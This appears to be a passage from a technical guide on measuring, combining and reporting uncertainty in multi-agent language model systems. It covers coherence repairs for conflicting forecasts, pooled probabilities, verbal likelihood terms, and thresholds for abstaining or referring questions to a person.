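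Both methods were built for a single agent. *Every Response Counts* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied SAUP to two conversing agents and found an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61. The paper's own method reruns the whole system several times and measures how hard the runs are to summarize with a few shared patterns. Its AUROC was 0.63 to 0.74 with the same two small open models, but about 0.56 on two of three benchmarks with GPT-4o. Repeated runs are also slow, so *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) uses a single run. It estimates the probability that each agent's output is wrong, taking into account the uncertainty in the outputs that agent received.

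AUROC measures how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so none of these results shows that a score is calibrated. A builder who wants to show users a probability has to use questions with known answers to fit a curve from scores to accuracy. The tests of SAUP and UProp did not include event forecasts.

### When the answer combines several probabilities

A written answer often depends on several claims. If it relies on five claims that each have a 90% probability, the chance that all five are true is 59% when the claims are independent. When they are related, that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

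Probabilities can also contradict one another. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a system that asked four specialists about which sector would produce the year's largest US AI startup listing. Each specialist estimated the chance for one sector, without knowing that the four sectors covered every possibility. Any one estimate was possible on its own, but together they summed to 2.50, and the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must sum to 1.

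Kotawala measures such a failure by the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest set that obeys the rules. For m exclusive outcomes, this is usually the amount by which the probabilities sum to more than 1, divided by √m, which here gives 1.50/2 = 0.75. He also proves that if each component's own probabilities are coherent and the system simply collects them, the whole is guaranteed to be coherent only when no logical rule links questions that different components answer. Averaging several agents' forecasts avoids the problem if every agent answers every question coherently, but it requires more calls.

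To see how often this happens, Kotawala made each of four mid-sized models' own answers coherent, then randomly divided linked questions among the models. The combined answers broke the rules for 94% of the sets of exclusive outcomes, 66% of the pairs of an event and its opposite, and smaller shares of the questions about "A and B" or "A or B". With stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 97.8% of the sets of exclusive outcomes still broke the rules. But these percentages include even tiny violations. The average distance was 0.118 for the mid-sized models and 0.072 for the stronger ones, and only 43% of the stronger models' sets had a distance above 0.05.

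Several obvious repairs worked only in part:

| Repair | Mean distance from coherence | Sets still above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 86% |
| Give specialists search results | 0.283 | 87% |
| Tell specialists about the other outcomes | 0.066 | 53% |
| Have a language model reconcile the numbers | 0.028 | 15% |
| Move to the nearest coherent set by formula | 0 | 0% |

The second and third rows cover a smaller group of 30 sets, whose average distance without repair was 0.260, so search slightly increased the distance. The formula also had an advantage, because Kotawala gave it the logical rules while the language models had to work them out. A strong reasoning model that could repeatedly question the specialists removed every violation in 200 trials, using nearly seven calls per outcome.

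For exclusive outcomes, the formula usually subtracts the same amount from every probability. In the startup example, that amount is 1.50/4, or 0.375. If the logical rules are correct, this correction reduces the total squared distance from the true probabilities. On resolved questions, it improved the Brier score for three of the four kinds of rule. The score for "A or B" questions got slightly worse, possibly because some recorded outcomes broke the rule. The benefit depends on how people use the probabilities. The correction raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.115 for bettors who divided their money in proportion to the stated probabilities, but by only 0.006 for bettors who first made the probabilities coherent themselves.

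### Why forcing consistency gains less accuracy

Suppose a system gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of not winning. The nearest pair that adds up to 100% is 65% and 35%. But suppose the first forecast used this week's polls, the second used last month's, and the right pair is 80% and 20%. The adjustment then halves the pair's total squared error, from 0.09 to 0.045, but makes the first forecast worse. It splits the discrepancy equally because it uses only the two numbers, with no information about which forecast is more reliable.

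Yuan and colleagues trained a model to use the reasons as well. For each question from ForecastBench, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a group of related ones: the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain in which each event implies the next, such as winning by at least 5% and winning by at least 1%. The GPT-5.1 forecaster answered every question in the group separately. The trained model, the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the forecasts and their reasoning and gave each question a new probability. It was rewarded about equally for accuracy and consistency, and also for staying close to the original forecasts.

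On the test questions, the same ones on which √3 failed to help, the results were:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations: opposites and alternatives | Change in violations: chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Mean of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

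Violations fell by 89% for opposites and 90% for sets of alternatives. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning from the trained model's input, its improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, almost the same as the formula's. This is good evidence that the larger improvement came from the reasoning. Training on past outcomes can't explain it alone, because the version without the reasoning had that training too.

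The Brier score covers only the original questions, since most of the invented ones have no recorded outcome. The formula's guarantee applies to the whole group of questions, so part of its benefit may go to questions that nobody scores.

The fairest comparison is with the mean of ten runs, because the trained model also draws on many forecasts per question. The trained model beats that mean by about three percentage points. The method also needs someone to identify which questions are related, handles only three kinds of relationship and requires a lot of computation for large groups. A builder with a few related questions can start by having each agent answer all of them together. If contradictions remain, the builder should use the reasons behind the forecasts to decide which number to change, and can then use the formula to remove any small discrepancy that remains.

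### What the final answer should contain

For a forecast that a company will file for a stock listing by March, the output might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Pooled probability | 76% (logarithmic pool, no extremizing) |
| First-round probabilities | 60%, 70% and 90% |
| Overlap among agents | Two run on the same model, and all three relied on one news article |
| Strongest reason for dissent | The company has not yet appointed an auditor |

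The pooled probability comes first because it is the number to act on. The range has to come from the first round, since discussion may have narrowed later ranges without adding evidence. Readers need to know how much the agents' evidence overlaps to interpret their agreement and to understand why the builder left the pool at 76%, when the same three forecasts would justify 97% if the evidence were independent.

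The strongest dissent may not come from the agent with the most extreme number, and a panel that agrees may offer no dissent. The builder can therefore ask every agent, in the first round, for the best reason its forecast could be wrong. If the panel has a track record, the output should also include how often events the panel forecast at around 76% have happened, because this is better evidence of the panel's reliability than agreement among the agents.

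It is tempting to present the range of 60% to 90% as the uncertainty about the event, but it only measures disagreement. For the plain mean p̄ of the agents' probabilities,

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + spread

The left side is the variance of the outcome if p̄ is right, and the spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from p̄. For this panel, 0.196 = 0.180 + 0.016, so disagreement makes up only 8% of the total. The rest is uncertainty that each agent already expressed in its own forecast. For written answers, *CoE* similarly adds the uncertainty within each model to the divergence between models.

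Ten good forecasters might all give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Their forecasts have zero spread, yet the outcome is as uncertain as a yes-or-no event can be. Ten copies of one model might also agree, all giving another event a 90% chance because they misread the same article. The formula then gives a variance of 0.09. If such events happen only 60% of the time, the true variance is 0.24, and the error can't be detected from the ten forecasts alone.

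Asking the same question again won't expose a confident error. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* describes models that confidently answer one version of a question wrongly but correctly answer another that needs the same knowledge. Varying the question can uncover some of these errors, but the only direct test of calibration is to compare stated confidence with outcomes. A wide spread in the agents' answers is still worth reporting as a warning, because it may mean that one agent found something the others missed or that they read the question differently.

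### What "likely" does to a probability

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different readers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%, while the US intelligence community uses it for 55% to 80%. A 60% forecast is therefore "likely" only under the US standard. Another agent that reads the word has to guess the number, and may turn 60% into 75%.

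Relaying a text can also change how certain it sounds. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed texts along chains of AI systems and found that texts with different degrees of certainty converged on moderate confidence. Such vague hedging can hide overconfidence, but it can also make a well-supported 97% read like a guess.

The final answer should print the pooled probability next to a word chosen from a fixed table, such as "likely" for 66% to 90%. Software should insert both after the language model has written the text. To check the wording, the builder can remove the number from the finished text, give the text to a fresh agent, and ask what probability it conveys. A consistent gap between that answer and the pooled probability means the text overstates or understates the claim.

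### When to abstain or ask a person

For questions with known answers, whether the system should answer depends on how much a wrong answer costs compared with sending the question to a person. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much, the expected cost of answering is 10(1 − p) times the cost of sending the question to a person, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The system should therefore answer only when p is above 90%. This rule fails if the confidence is inflated, as it was for the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, so the builder must apply the threshold to recalibrated probabilities. In the same study, estimates made before an agent attempted a task separated successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, which suggests that some tasks could go to a person before any agent starts.

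A threshold can also come with a statistical guarantee. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, first lower the panel's confidence score when its agents disagree about the facts. They then choose the threshold with Learn-Then-Test, a procedure that limits the expected false discovery rate (the share of accepted claims that are wrong). With a limit of 2%, their method accepted 71.7% of the correct claims (its recall), compared with 47.4% for simpler baselines.

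Learn-Then-Test runs a hypothesis test on each possible threshold, using labelled examples. It assumes that a threshold is unsafe until the examples give strong evidence that its error rate is below the limit. To show with 95% confidence that a single preset threshold keeps errors below 2%, a builder needs 149 accepted claims with no errors, or 236 with one error. Testing many thresholds requires stricter evidence, because each extra test is another chance for an unsafe threshold to pass by luck.

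The standard guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the future claims are independent draws from the same source. A new model, a new topic or a change in the search tool can break that assumption. Related claims, such as many from one document, also make it less accurate. The guarantee does not cover each kind of claim separately, so an overall error rate of 2% could include a 20% error rate on legal questions if those are rare.

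Shared errors are a particular problem for this method because agents that agree on a falsehood receive no penalty for disagreement. The guarantee can still hold if such errors are as common in the labelled examples as in later use, since the procedure will then set a stricter threshold. If they become more common after deployment, the error rate can exceed the limit even when the agents fully agree.

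Event forecasts need a different rule because a 50% forecast may be the best anyone can do. Withholding every forecast near 50% would discard good information and leave the user with only the confident ones. It makes more sense to involve a person who could find out something the agents couldn't, or when the agents disagree about a fact that would change the user's decision. Contradictory probabilities are another good reason to involve a person. In Kotawala's tests, the quarter of cases with the largest contradictions had substantial losses, while the half with the smallest had no measurable loss.

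The person who receives the case should see the pooled probability, the agents' first-round probabilities, and the strongest dissent. The system should also store the probability it would have given. Once the outcomes are known, the builder can score the stored probabilities alongside the person's judgments to see whether the referrals were worthwhile.
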